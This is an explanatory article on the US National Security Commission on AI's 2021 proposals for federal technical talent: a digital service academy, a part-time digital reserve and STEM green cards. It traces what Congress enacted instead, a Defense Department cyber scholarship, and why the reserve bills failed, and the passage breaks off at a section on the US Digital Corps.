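# The US AI commission's 2021 proposals for government AI talent, and what became of them

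## What did the commission think was wrong, and what did it propose?

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was an independent, 15-member federal body that advised the US Congress and the President on artificial intelligence (AI) from 2019 to 2021. In its final report, in March 2021, it said that a shortage of technical staff was the main obstacle to the government's use of AI for national security. Its proposals included a civilian university for future public servants, a part-time reserve of technologists, and permanent residence for foreign students who earn doctorates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) at American universities.

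### The commission and its powers

Congress created the commission in its annual defence policy law for fiscal year 2019, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The American Institute of Physics identifies Elise Stefanik, a Republican representative from New York, as the key lawmaker behind the provision. The commission's task, according to the Federal Register (2020), was to "consider the methods and means necessary to advance the development of artificial intelligence" and related technologies for the country's security and defence.

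Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission. Robert Work, Deputy Secretary of Defense from 2014 to 2017, was vice chair. The other members included senior executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, as well as former officials and academics.

Members of Congress appointed 12 of the 15 commissioners. The statute placed the commission in the executive branch, but Trump (2018), in *Statement on Signing the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, objected that a body with so many congressional appointees could not belong to that branch, and said his administration would treat it as independent. Either way, its role was advisory. It could take briefings, publish findings and draft proposals, but it could not fund a programme, hire anyone into an agency or order an agency to act.

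The commission began work in March 2019, issued an interim report that November and dissolved on 1 October 2021. It timed its recommendations to the congressional calendar. Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Written Testimony*, told a House subcommittee that AI was moving too fast for the commission to "retreat for a year" before reporting, so it sent Congress a memo of recommendations each quarter. It set out the academy and the reserve in its July 2020 memo, eight months before the final report.

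### How a recommendation becomes law

The President or an agency head can adopt some recommendations under existing law, but the rest need a statute. NSCAI tried to make it quicker to introduce a bill by writing the legislative text itself. Both NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) and its *The Final Report* include an appendix of this text. Stephen Lynch, a Massachusetts Democrat, praised the draft at a joint hearing on 12 March 2021, telling colleagues it was "all worked out, pretty much", according to the transcript in the House Armed Services Committee's *Final Recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

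The commission relied mainly on the NDAA to get its proposals into law. Because Congress passes one every year, members attach smaller measures to it that might never get a vote alone. In a 2020 amendment list (U.S. House of Representatives, 2020), for example, Stefanik's package of NSCAI recommendations is in the same group of amendments as a request that the Navy's research office look into reflecting sunlight in the atmosphere.

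This route worked well for modest proposals. James Langevin, the Rhode Island Democrat who chaired the subcommittee on cyber and innovative technologies, told the March 2021 hearing that the commission's first-quarter recommendations had yielded 13 provisions in the NDAA for fiscal year 2021, most of them about the AI workforce. The commission itself counted more than 19 recommendations, according to ExecutiveGov's *National Security Commission on AI to Disband in October; Robert Work Quoted*. Langevin was counting provisions from one package, which may explain the difference. The workforce measures that Schmidt and colleagues endorsed in the pending bills included a pilot scheme to judge applicants by a portfolio of their work, and unclassified offices where new staff could start while they waited for a security clearance.

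MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that neither chamber's defence bill that year included the academy or the reserve. That is weak evidence of opposition, since the House committee was already amending its bill at the start of July. Jurisdiction was a more lasting difficulty. Langevin said the final report had over 100 recommendations, of which a little over 50 fell to the Armed Services Committee. Immigration law, for example, belongs to the judiciary committees.

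Even a proposal that gets into the NDAA may have no money behind it. The NDAA only authorizes programmes, as LegiList notes in its summary of the 2019 act, meaning that it permits or requires them. Congress provides the money in separate appropriations bills. In NSCAI's *Second Quarter Recommendations*, the July 2020 memo, the commission therefore asked Congress to authorize the academy and to appropriate $40 million over two years for its initial administrative costs. It also asked for a statute and $16 million over two years for the reserve.

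### The diagnosis

NSCAI's *Technical Talent in Government*, the published summary of chapter 6 of the final report, describes an "alarming talent deficit" in the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies and calls it the "greatest impediment to the U.S. being AI-ready by 2025". Work said at the hearing that "AI-ready" meant having the foundations in place for widespread use of AI across the armed forces. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work called the talent deficit the "single greatest inhibitor" to buying, building and fielding AI for national security.

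"Buying" matters in that list because an obvious response to a staff shortage is to hire contractors. The commission argued that government should do some development itself, rather than keep only project management and data work and outsource the rest. It said that an agency that relies solely on contractors for digital expertise stops understanding the technology well enough to judge what they are selling. Several commissioners worked for companies that sell software and computing to the government, so the argument is hard to dismiss as self-interest.

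NSCAI also argued that better recruiting could not close the gap, because the country had too few technologists to recruit. It compared more than 430,000 open computer science jobs in 2020 with 71,000 new computer science graduates a year. The comparison somewhat overstates the shortage, because it compares vacancies at one point in time with graduates over a whole year, and because employers fill many such vacancies with experienced people or people who studied something else.

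Before 2021, two federal programmes supplied much of the government's new technical talent through scholarship for service, in which the government pays for a degree and the graduate owes a period of work in return. CyberCorps, run by the National Science Foundation and the Office of Personnel Management, produced an average of 275 graduates a year between 2015 and 2019. SMART, the Defense Department's programme, produced about 315 a year between 2016 and 2019, but only about 51 percent of its 2019 awards went to students in digital fields. If that share also held for graduates, the two programmes together sent the government about 435 digital specialists a year.

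Each student cost roughly $70,000 a year. The commission thought the programmes worked, and reported that CyberCorps placed 92 to 95 percent of its graduates. It recommended 185 more scholarships a year across the two programmes, for about $13 million, but said this would still not be enough. It also complained that scholarship students, spread across many universities (more than 70 for CyberCorps alone), arrived without the shared training and sense of mission that military officers have.

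The commission offered little measurement to support either complaint. The July 2020 memo gives no figure for how many technical staff the government needed, and the commission proposed that the Office of Personnel Management work out the gaps while the academy was being set up. The commission based its point about shared culture on an analogy with the military academies and gave no evidence of how CyberCorps or SMART graduates had fared inside their agencies. It is plausible that 435 people a year was far too few for a government of that size, but the commission did not establish how large the shortfall was.

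### The proposals and how they fit together

The United States Digital Service Academy would be an accredited university modeled on the five military service academies. Students would pay no tuition, and graduates would have to work for five years as civil servants anywhere in the federal government.

The National Reserve Digital Corps would recruit people who wanted to keep their existing technical careers. Members would work for the government as advisers, instructors or developers for at least 38 days a year, roughly what a military reservist serves.

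The third proposal, which concerned the national pool of talent, was to give green cards (lawful permanent residence) to foreign students who earned STEM doctorates at American universities. Gilman Louie, the commissioner who presented the idea at the March 2021 hearing, wanted it to come with "appropriate screening".

The academy would train new staff, and the reserve would borrow existing experts. The green cards would enlarge the pool of workers available to both government and industry, though many recipients would presumably go to industry. The proposals would also take effect at very different times. Stefanik pointed out at the hearing that the academy would need seven years to graduate its first class, while the commission's deadline for being AI-ready was 2025. Mignon Clyburn, the commissioner who led on workforce questions, replied that the reserve, larger scholarship programmes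 and new corps inside the agencies could start sooner.

Those corps were the least conspicuous part of the plan. NSCAI wanted departments and selected agencies each to create a Digital Corps, with the Army's Medical Corps as the model. The Army manages doctors separately because their skills do not fit its ordinary career system, and the commission thought the same was true of programmers and data scientists. A Digital Corps would recruit and train its members, move them in and out of technical posts, set standards for their qualifications and manage their promotion. Reservists would belong to one of these corps as well. (The US Digital Corps, a fellowship that the government launched in August 2021, is a different thing despite the name.)

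Alongside the corps, the commission wanted formal career fields in software development, data science and AI. Clyburn gave the House Armed Services Committee a list of four priorities, with career fields first, as the "most critical" for the AI workforce, and the academy last. Her order fits the commission's diagnosis better than the publicity did, because the academy, the reserve and the green cards would all bring people in, but only the corps, the career fields and better equipment would change the conditions they found there.

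### Pay or meaningful work?

NSCAI thought the biggest obstacle to recruiting digital talent was the perception, "and too often the reality", that technologists in government struggle to do meaningful work with modern tools. It ranked this above pay, though it accepted that the government does not compete with private salaries, that its hiring is cumbersome and that security clearances are slow.

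The commission's footnote for this claim cites staff discussions in May 2019 with the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel that Schmidt chaired at the time, and the Defense Digital Service, a Pentagon team that employed technologists in temporary posts. Members of the Defense Digital Service had already accepted federal pay, so they would probably rank other complaints higher. The discussions did not include people who had looked at the salary and never applied.

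The testimony about people leaving is stronger. Clyburn told the hearing that many of the military and civilian experts the commission met at the start had since left government "because they were unable to continue working on AI". Schmidt described a young analyst of cyber attacks who was due to move to a non-technical post the following week as part of his normal rotation. These are anecdotes, but they come from people in a position to know. They concern retention and do not show why others decline to join.

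An outsider's article, published before the final report, partly supports the commission. James Ryseff, a RAND Corporation analyst who had spent 13 years as a software engineer, wrote *How to (Actually) Recruit Talent for the AI Challenge* for the online magazine War on the Rocks in response to a call for ideas from Schmidt and Work. Ryseff (2020) blamed several problems that have little to do with salary. The Pentagon's software jobs were rarely in the cities where the best engineers live. Its managers passed over candidates who might leave after a few years, although the typical employee at a large technology company had been there for less than three. New hires waited half a year or more for a clearance, then faced further delays in getting data and the programming tools they were used to.

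The jobs' location, the managers' preferences and the wait for clearance affect recruitment. Problems with data and tools arise after hiring and have more effect on whether people stay. Ryseff urged the Pentagon to fix its working environment "regardless of what pay and benefits it offers", which is close to the commission's position. But he also wrote that top engineers are worth higher pay, because software firms believe their best people contribute ten or even a hundred times as much as average ones. He cared less than the commission about keeping people for a career. He argued from experience in the industry, without survey data.

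More recent figures suggest that pay is harder to dismiss as a problem, at least for entry-level jobs. *The Pentagon Needs AI Talent, but Can't Attract & Keep It*, a 2026 brief from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compares a data scientist job at GS-7, a common entry grade for graduates on the federal pay scale, with an offer from a mid-tier technology firm. The federal job pays about $55,000, or 38 percent of the $145,000 private salary. The comparison uses a fictional candidate and a single illustrative offer, not a market average. The brief also cites RAND interviews with private-sector recruiters, who agreed emphatically that federal pay was insufficient. One said that their company paid software engineers more than the law allows the most senior civil servants to earn.

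This evidence about recruitment comes from people who watch candidates choose between offers, and it counts against the commission's ranking without quite overturning it. The fictional graduate knows the salary and applies for the government job anyway, giving up only after more than five weeks without a reply. Americans for Responsible Innovation found that the Defense Department has no comprehensive data on which of its AI specialists leave or why, so nobody has been able to check the commission's claim about retention, which is the part with the best anecdotes behind it.

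The commission's plans did not raise the entry salary. Under the July 2020 memo, academy graduates and scholarship holders would start at GS-7 and rise to GS-11 by the end of a service obligation of three to five years. In exchange for a free degree, they would commit to work at a wage that many would otherwise refuse. Reservists would keep their private salaries for most of the year. Both designs work around the gap between government and private pay, but graduates would be free to leave for private jobs once their obligation ended.

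## Why was the Digital Service Academy never built, and what was enacted instead?

Congress never authorized the Digital Service Academy. In December 2022 it instead passed a Defense Department scholarship programme for students at existing colleges and called it an academy. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, the New York Democrat who introduced the measure, had campaigned for a campus a year earlier.

### Four years at the academy

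The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, proposed a digital military academy in 2019. NSCAI preferred a civilian one because the military academies already produced hundreds of computer scientists, engineers and mathematicians a year, and because a school that didn't train officers would need less land and could teach a simpler curriculum.

Under the commission's July 2020 plan, students would pay nothing for tuition, room or board. First-year students would all study American history, government, law, writing, mathematics, computing and natural science, then spend the summer at a private company. Early in their second year, they would choose a technical major and apply for a security clearance. The majors included AI, cybersecurity, molecular biology and design. In the summer after their second year, students would intern at two government agencies.

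Students would commit to five years of government service by attending the first day of their third year. Under NSCAI's draft bill, students who dropped out after four semesters would have to repay some of their costs, and graduates who left government early would repay the cost of their education, less a fifth for each year they had served. After another summer at a company, fourth-year students would rank the agencies and career fields they wanted, and the academy would match their choices to the government's needs. They would graduate into GS-7 jobs, ideally with at least a secret clearance.

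Starting the security clearance process two years early was probably the most practical idea in the design, because it would remove one of the delays that drive recruits away. The internships were riskier, because students would spend two of their three summers at companies that could offer them more money than the government as soon as their five years of government service ended.

### The cost and the 2025 deadline

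The $40 million that NSCAI requested did not cover land or buildings, and its July 2020 plan did not estimate their cost. That plan allowed the academy to accept gifts towards its start-up costs, and the March 2021 final report included private money in its basic description of the academy. The request to Congress stayed at $40 million, according to the budget table that Federal Budget IQ (2021) reproduced.

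Classes would begin with 500 students at the start of the third year, a large intake compared with CyberCorps, which had averaged about 189 graduates a year since 2001.

If Congress had authorized the academy in the NDAA for fiscal year 2022, which became law at the end of December 2021, the plan's timetable would have had the first students arriving in 2024 and graduating in 2028. Under the draft bill, the first class would have started three years after enactment, which in practice probably means autumn 2025, with graduation in 2029. Either way, the first students would have been in their first or second year when the commission's 2025 deadline for being AI-ready arrived, and the university probably would not yet have earned full accreditation.

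Robert Work nevertheless said in March 2021 that the academy would take "maybe a year to stand up" and would help meet the 2025 goal, Federal News Network reported. But under the commission's own schedule, the academy could have supplied some summer interns at best by 2025, and its graduates would mostly have served in government in the 2030s.

### Was a campus the right answer?

The commission had considered a network of existing colleges, which is roughly what Congress later chose. José-Marie Griffiths, a commissioner and the president of Dakota State University, told Federal News Network that the commission decided against a network because it would have duplicated the CyberCorps scholarships and would not have produced the "leadership culture" that a single institution could develop.

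NSCAI supported its analogy with the military academies by noting that they supply only 15 to 20 percent of new junior officers but a much larger share of senior leaders, including 29 Chiefs of Naval Operations from the Naval Academy. The comparison is suggestive, but a Naval Academy graduate spends a career in one service whose top ranks are full of fellow graduates, while the digital academy's graduates would have scattered across the government and worked under managers who had studied elsewhere. The military academies also select ambitious applicants, some of whom would have risen without attending.

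Schramm, a retired Navy officer, and Lyons, a retired Marine Corps officer, called the academy "an excellent idea" in *Making a U.S. Digital Service Academy Work* (War on the Rocks, 2020) but worried about who would teach there. They argued that technical skills fade once people leave the top of their field, so much of the faculty should serve fixed terms, perhaps four years alongside a single class, or teach part-time while working for a company or another university. They wanted the campus near a technology hub such as Austin or Silicon Valley so that teachers could change jobs without moving their families. NSCAI, by contrast, planned to hire tenure-track professors and add part-time teachers from industry.

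Schramm and Lyons feared an "ivory tower", where permanent staff would measure the academy against its own targets, and bureaucratic rules would shut out industry, other universities and foreign partners. They would have judged it by the problems that AI solved in government rather than the number of papers its professors published. They also wanted technologists to move freely between government and industry, and rejected the idea that a government career of under 20 years is a failure. Accepting shorter careers is sensible for technologists, but it weakens the case for a campus, because people who leave after five years have little time to change an agency's culture unless they come back.

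Philip Altbach, a higher education researcher at Boston College, would rather have given the money to community colleges. He told Times Higher Education (*Call for new US tech university to feed graduates into government*, 2020) that $40 million was "insufficient" to set up a university and that the administration of the day might politicize it. His complaint about money is slightly unfair, since NSCAI never meant the $40 million to cover buildings, but the plan didn't give a full cost. In the same article, Rafael Reif, the president of MIT, welcomed the academy as a competitor and a source of collaborators.

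Gillibrand asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, to find out what federal technology managers thought. For GAO's *Digital Services* (2021), 15 people from agencies, universities and nonprofits met online for half a day in October 2021. They thought that master's graduates might suit agencies better than bachelor's graduates, because agencies needed people who could lead projects. One said it took nine months on average to bring in a new employee. Two said that digital staff already started at GS-9 or higher, at least two grades above what the academy's graduates would get. Another participant's agency had hired AI specialists before it had the equipment and projects for them, and most of them left.

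Participants also warned that agencies at their staffing caps could not take on graduates and would have to keep relying on contractors even if their budgets grew. This seems the most serious objection. An early clearance would shorten the wait to start work without creating a vacancy. NSCAI's draft bill required an interagency group to take the "necessary steps" for agencies to hire graduates, but provided no extra posts.

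GAO, however, collected opinions and did not measure demand. One participant's agency had over 2,000 digital vacancies, but nobody estimated how many graduates the government as a whole could hire. The list of participants includes nobody from the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, although the commission's diagnosis was mainly about them. GAO summarized what the participants said and did not recommend building anything, so IEEE-USA, the American arm of an engineers' association, overstated GAO's position when it later wrote that GAO had "endorsed the concept".

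### From campus to scholarship

NSCAI drafted a complete bill, the "United States Digital Service Academy Act", but no member of Congress appears to have introduced one under that title. Ron Wyden of Oregon introduced a bill on a similar subject, S. 1957, in the U.S. Senate (2021), but it concerned digital services in state and local government.

Members of Congress had proposed a civilian academy before. The U.S. Senate's *Public Service Academy Act of 2007* (2007) would have created one for public servants in general. It did not pass, although its cosponsors included Joe Biden, Edward Kennedy and the Texas Republican Kay Bailey Hutchison.

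The digital academy had supporters on the committees that write the NDAA. Mike Rogers of Alabama, the senior Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, backed it in March 2021, according to Seapower's *Congressman Supports Defense Digital Service Academy for Cyber, AI*. He imagined a school that could award anything from a certificate to a doctorate. Gillibrand, who chaired the Senate Armed Services subcommittee on personnel, wanted a university that would send several hundred civilian graduates a year to agencies across the government.

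Senator Kirsten Gillibrand got a study into the NDAA for fiscal year 2022. The Defense Department had until 1 January 2023 to assess a National Cyber Academy for both military and civilian students, and until 1 January 2025 to work out how many cyber staff it needed, according to her office's *NDAA Final Language Includes Roadmap To Establish Gillibrand's Seminal Cyber Academy* (2021). Nextgov/FCW's *NDAA requires DOD to report on prospects for a 'cyber academy'* reported that the results would help her write a bill for the academy.

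Congress created a scholarship programme without waiting for the reports. By the summer of 2022 both the House bill and the Senate committee's bill for the next fiscal year included versions of it, and the final version became law on 23 December, nine days before the first report was due. In Nextgov/FCW's *Gillibrand subs military-services style cyber academy idea for DOD scholarship program*, Gillibrand's spokesperson called the scholarships "more a bridge" towards a campus, which remained her long-term goal but would take years to build. A House source said the provision came from NSCAI's recommendation but had been "modified substantially".

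The spokesperson's explanation is believable but incomplete, since a campus would have taken just as long in 2021, when Gillibrand was calling for one. Committee boundaries probably mattered too. The Senate sent the 2007 bill to its Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, which does not write the NDAA. A university for the whole civil service would presumably have gone to the same committee, whereas a scholarship that trains people for the Defense Department fits easily into a defence bill. A scholarship also needs no site, faculty or accreditation.

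### What Congress enacted

Under U.S. Congress' *FY2023 NDAA, Section 1535* (2022), the Defense Department pays for up to five years of study, including a stipend for room and board, and the student then works for the department for the same length of time. At least half the money must go to students at colleges that take part in an existing department grant scheme. At least 5 percent must support two-year associate degrees, which slightly reflects Altbach's preference for community colleges.

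| | NSCAI's proposed academy | The enacted scholarship |
|---|---|---|
| Campus | One new federal university | None; students attend existing colleges |
| Employer | Any federal department or agency | The Defense Department, and later the intelligence agencies for up to 10 percent of graduates |
| Service owed | Five years | One year for each year of funding |
| Subjects | Digital fields, also physics, biology and design, with a common core | Cyber and digital fields, including AI, data management and cyber law |
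| Scale | First class of 500 | 75 new scholars in 2025 |

Much of this already existed. Alice Smitley, the programme's manager, traces it to a scholarship that Congress authorized in 2000. *DoW Cyber Service Academy Updates* (Smitley, 2026) lists three name changes since then (DoW stands for Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department). The programme became the Cyber Scholarship Program in 2017, the Cyber and Digital Service Academy under section 1535, and the Cyber Service Academy under section 1533 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2024. In section 1535, Congress gave a new name and new rules to a programme that was more than 20 years old, although the text reads as if it were founding a new institution.

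It then tried to make the programme much bigger with the 2024 act, which required 1,000 scholarships by the 2025-26 school year, according to the Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Senator Gillibrand Announces Expansion Of Her Cyber Service Academy Scholarship Program* (2023). Her office did not make clear whether this was a yearly number or a running total. By Smitley's count, the 2025 cohort had 75 new scholars and 117 returning ones, at 61 colleges. The University of North Georgia's *Students receive record 4 DoD cyber scholarships* (2025) put the new awards nationwide at fewer than 30. Smitley's count is more likely to be right because her office runs the programme, but even her total of 192 is less than a fifth of 1,000.

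The sponsors had hoped for as many as 500 graduates a year. Lack of money is the most likely reason for the shortfall. Soon after the 2022 law passed, IEEE-USA predicted that the department would move slowly until Congress appropriated funds. The University of North Georgia received $199,674 for its four students, or about $50,000 each for the year. At that rate, 1,000 scholarships would cost about $50 million a year, more than NSCAI wanted for administering the academy in its first two years.

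The government also gets less work from each student than the academy would have provided. Florida State University's *DoW Cyber Service Academy* lists only third-year, fourth-year and graduate students as eligible for 2026-27, so an undergraduate who joins as early as possible and stops at a bachelor's degree owes two years of service. If all 75 new scholars in the 2025 intake did that, they would owe 150 years of work in total, whereas a full class of 500 academy graduates would have owed 2,500.

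In July 2025 the Senate's defence bill for the next fiscal year included funding to roughly double the number of scholarships and encouraged the department to admit first- and second-year students, according to the Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand Announces FY2026 Defense Bill Wins* (2025). The programme's application system closed on 30 September 2025, and a government shutdown delayed its replacement, according to Purdue University's notice to students, *DoW Cyber Service Academy, Apply by 2/17*. Applications did not close until February 2026, and George Mason University expected the selections in late May or early June.

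The programme office also planned a four-day boot camp in Washington that July, where new scholars would meet their agencies and one another. The boot camp is the part of the programme that comes closest to providing the shared culture Griffiths wanted from a campus.

### Other scholarships and later ideas

NSCAI requested 185 extra scholarships a year, 100 for the Defense Department's SMART scheme and 85 for CyberCorps. SMART has since grown by more than the 100 requested. DVIDS's *SMART Scholarship-for-Service Program Builds the DoD STEM Workforce* announced over 600 new awards, nearly twice the average of 315 a year between 2016 and 2019. (NSCAI described those 315 as graduates, but it was probably counting awards, because its total of 1,262 scholarships over the four years gives the same average.) If the 2019 proportion still holds, about half the new awards are in digital fields. It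 is unclear whether the commission's request contributed to the increase.

CyberCorps also seems to have grown. It had placed about 3,600 graduates by mid-2020 and, according to Nextgov/FCW, over 4,500 by late 2022. That is very roughly 360 a year, up from 275 before 2020, although many of these graduates must have won their scholarships before the commission made its request.

By 2026 Gillibrand was also pursuing a different kind of institution, a separate military service for cyber operations under the Army. *Push for new Cyber Force service branch narrowly fails in the Senate* (Novelly, 2026) reported that the Senate defeated her amendment to create it. In July 2026 the Pentagon closed applications for its cyber apprenticeships early after receiving more than 15,000, and an official promised more positions within weeks, according to *Pentagon closes cyber apprenticeship applications early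 after receiving over 15,000* (Graham, 2026). Applying takes little effort, and many of the applicants may have been unqualified. Still, Schramm and Lyons had expected students to come if the offer was good enough, and the response suggests that the Defense Department is at least as short of training places as it is of people who want them.

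## What happened to the part-time reserve, and what other routes into government opened?

Congress never passed a law creating the National Reserve Digital Corps. The House approved a reduced version in 2022 as part of its annual defence bill, but the final law left it out, and two later bills died in committee. Since then the government has mostly recruited young technologists for full-time, two-year jobs. The nearest thing to a part-time reserve is an Army unit for technology executives, which had seven members in June 2026.

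### How the reserve would have worked

NSCAI had concluded from conversations with industry experts and academics that many technologists would help the government part-time but would not leave their careers, even temporarily. It did not estimate how many would join the reserve. Members would be special government employees, a legal category for people who work for the government no more than 130 days in any 365. The 38-day minimum reflected the military reserves' usual two or three days a month plus two weeks a year.

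Reservists would work in teams called nodes. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending and management, would choose a full-time official to lead each node. That official would recruit members from anywhere in the country and decide who was good enough. Members would need to pass a background check and could not work for a foreign government, but they would not have to be US citizens. OMB would handle paperwork, security clearances and access to software tools.

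An agency that needed help would contact a node or OMB and pay for the project, including the reservists' time. Node leaders could also start projects that no agency had requested, and the plan did not make clear who would pay for those.

In a hypothetical example from the commission, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) wants to improve a database and train its staff in data management. A node of health data specialists sends four people for 14 days to update the database and two people for 10 days to do the training. That is 76 days of work in total, the combined yearly minimum for two reservists.

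To attract members, NSCAI proposed paying up to $50,000 per member for courses, conferences, degrees or student loans. It also proposed scholarships covering full tuition for up to four years. Scholarship students would spend six weeks of each summer in a government internship, then serve five years in the reserve. The scholarship terms were generous. Five years at 38 days a year is 190 days of work, so a student whose tuition cost $30,000 a year for four years would receive about $630 for each day owed, on top of pay. By comparison, an academy graduate would have owed five years of full-time work.

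The reserve would have started small. OMB was to set up a central office within six months of the law's passage and five nodes within nine. The $16 million that NSCAI requested for the first two years had to cover administration, scholarships and education benefits. Even if all of it had gone to the $50,000 benefit, it would have covered only 320 reservists.

### The House bill

Tony Gonzales, a Texas Republican, and Robin Kelly, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the *National Digital Reserve Corps Act* (2021) that July. Will Hurd, a former Texas representative, had pushed something similar for years, as a Federal News Network interviewer reminded Gonzales. But much of the bill clearly comes from the commission. As in the commission's proposal, reservists would be special government employees, and the list of their tasks, from "data triage" to help with acquisition, follows NSCAI's almost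 item by item.

Gonzales and Kelly moved the reserve from OMB to the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal property and purchasing and runs several technology programmes. Reservists would sign up for three years and work at least 30 days a year. The sponsors dropped the nodes, so GSA would set the qualifications and assign people itself. They also dropped the scholarships and the $50,000 entitlement, but GSA could pay for training if Congress funded it. They kept job protection and the commission's idea of asking both agencies and reservists to evaluate each project.

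The bill's purpose also shifted. The text does not contain the words "artificial intelligence", and in a statement from Rep. Robin Kelly's office, Gonzales presented the bill as a response to ransomware and other cyberattacks.

The bill's terms were unattractive to reservists because it capped their pay at $10,000 a year, or $333 a day for 30 days. Americans for Responsible Innovation compared government and industry salaries that work out at about $210 and nearly $560 a day. Someone on that industry salary would lose money by serving, and experienced engineers, whom the reserve most needed, would lose more. Because the cap was annual, a reservist who worked the full 130 days would earn at most $77 a day.

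The bill also included a fine for people who volunteered and then refused every assignment. They could owe the government as much as they would have earned over the three years, up to $30,000, plus the cost of any training, though GSA could waive the fine.

| Version | Introduced | Cosponsors | Last action |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 4818, 117th Congress | 29 July 2021 | 11 (8 Democrats, 3 Republicans) | Referral to the House oversight committee, same day |
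| Amendment to the House NDAA for fiscal year 2023, 117th Congress | July 2022 | Not applicable | Passed the House; absent from the final law |
| H.R. 162, 118th Congress | 9 January 2023 | 2 (1 Democrat, 1 Republican) | Referral to the House oversight committee, same day |
| H.R. 3855, 118th Congress | 6 June 2023 | 10 (7 Democrats, 3 Republicans) | Referral to the oversight and armed services committees, same day |

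The cosponsor counts come from ProPublica's *H.R.4818* (2021) and *H.R.3855* (2023) and LegiScan's *Bill Sponsors* (2023). The January version of the bill, U.S. Congress' *National Digital Reserve Corps Act* (2023), kept the original terms and the $30 million authorization and changed only the year in which the money would expire.

The 2022 amendment came closest to becoming law. Gonzales told Federal News Network that there were more than 800 amendments to that year's defence bill, and Nextgov's *Lawmakers Propose a Federal Reserve Corps for Digital Talent* (2023) confirmed that the House passed his amendment but the final bill excluded it. The same law created the Defense Department scholarship, so Congress was willing to act on at least one of the commission's workforce ideas that month. It is unclear why the reserve was dropped, but one plausible reason is that a GSA programme for every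 agency was a poor fit for a defence bill, as the academy had been.

Gonzales and Kelly do not appear to have reintroduced the bill in the 119th Congress, which ends in January 2027. Zachary Nunn, an Iowa Republican, has introduced a bill for a different sort of reserve. His bill would train private experts to take temporary federal posts during declared national defence emergencies, according to PolicyRisk's *FORCE Act*. It would not give agencies the routine help that NSCAI had in mind.

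### What could 1,000 reservists do?

If 1,000 people had joined and each had worked 38 days a year, the reserve would have provided 38,000 days of work annually. A full-time federal employee is paid for about 260 days a year, so the reserve would have equaled 146 full-time staff, or 115 at the bill's 30 days each. Full-time staff don't work on holidays or when they are on leave, and allowing for that raises the figures to roughly 169 and 133.

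Those are small numbers. A reserve of 1,000 would have supplied about a third as much labour as the roughly 435 digital specialists CyberCorps and SMART together sent to the government each year.

The hope was that the reserve's members would be much better than anyone an agency could hire. If they are, counting days understates the reserve's value. An experienced engineer might need only a week to see that an agency is planning to buy the wrong thing. Members could also use a short stint to teach a course, sort out a neglected data set or advise on a technical plan. But short stints are a poor way to build or maintain a large system, because somebody has to keep it running for the rest of the year.

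Burgan, a MeriTalk reporter, wrote that critics of the bill thought 30 days a year was too little to benefit agencies' cybersecurity. NSCAI had already accepted that part-time staff "are not a substitute for full-time employees". The critics still have a point, because reservists would move from project to project, and each new agency would have to give them accounts, data and some background. If that took five days, it would use up a sixth of a 30-day year. Thirty days was a minimum, but the pay cap gave reservists little reason to work more.

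### Conflicts of interest, clearances and employers

Most reservists would have another employer, whose interests could conflict with their government work. NSCAI proposed making reservists responsible for spotting these conflicts and recusing themselves. This safeguard seems weak, because NSCAI also wanted reservists to help agencies buy technology, and the people who know most about an agency's systems often work for companies that sell to it. In the commission's example, one of the reservists helping the CDC works full-time for a healthcare company. Federal ethics law bars special government employees from official matters that affect their employer's finances. Gonzales and Kelly added no further rules.

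NSCAI expected every reservist to apply for a clearance, but said that much of the work needed to modernize the government was unclassified. A long wait for clearance would also hurt reservists less than full-time recruits, because reservists would already have jobs. Both points are fair, but uncleared reservists would be least useful to the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, which were the commission's main concern. It also takes a lot of work to fully investigate someone who works for the government only 30 days a year.

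Supervision would have been harder under the bill than under the commission's plan. Under the plan, a node leader would have known the reservists, chosen the team and answered for the quality of its work. The bill had no nodes, so the host agency would probably have had to direct the reservists, and an agency that needs outside engineers may have nobody who can judge their work. The bill did let the agency end an assignment.

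Neither design required employers to consent or paid them for lost time. Members would have the same rights as military reservists, whose employers already have to accept absences of about this length. That is a reasonable precedent for a large company. A start-up with five engineers might find it harder to lose one for six weeks, and its owner might hesitate to hire a reservist even if the law prohibited discrimination.

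### Executives in the Army Reserve

In June 2025 the Army created Detachment 201, a unit of senior technology executives who serve part-time as advisers, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025). The first four members included the chief technology officers of Meta and Palantir, which sells data software to the military. Three more joined on 10 June 2026, including the chief technology officer of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit* (2026) reported that the Navy intends to copy the idea.

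*Big Tech execs join Army Reserve as conflict concerns grow* (Stan, 2026) reported that members must serve at least 112 hours a year, or 14 eight-hour days, and can work remotely. At that minimum, the seven members together work 98 days a year, well under half of one full-time job. They have advised on munitions supply chains, investment in the defence industry, and strategies for autonomous systems and for countering drones.

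Detachment 201 resembles the commission's proposed reserve in that its members keep their private careers, but there is no clear sign that the Army took the idea from the commission. The commission wanted a civilian body, partly to reach people who could not or would not become military reservists. It wanted developers and instructors as well as advisers.

The conflict-of-interest problem is more serious here, because an executive who advises generals on what kinds of technology to invest in has many more chances to favour an employer than an engineer who repairs a database for two weeks. All seven entered as lieutenant colonels, a rank that usually takes a career officer more than ten years to reach, and Stan noted that their companies hold billions of dollars in defence contracts.

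### Two-year jobs for younger technologists

The General Services Administration runs the US Digital Corps, a fellowship that hires people early in their careers for two years of full-time work. Nick Sinai and Chris Kuang proposed it in December 2020 through the Day One Project, a policy programme of the Federation of American Scientists, rather than through the commission.

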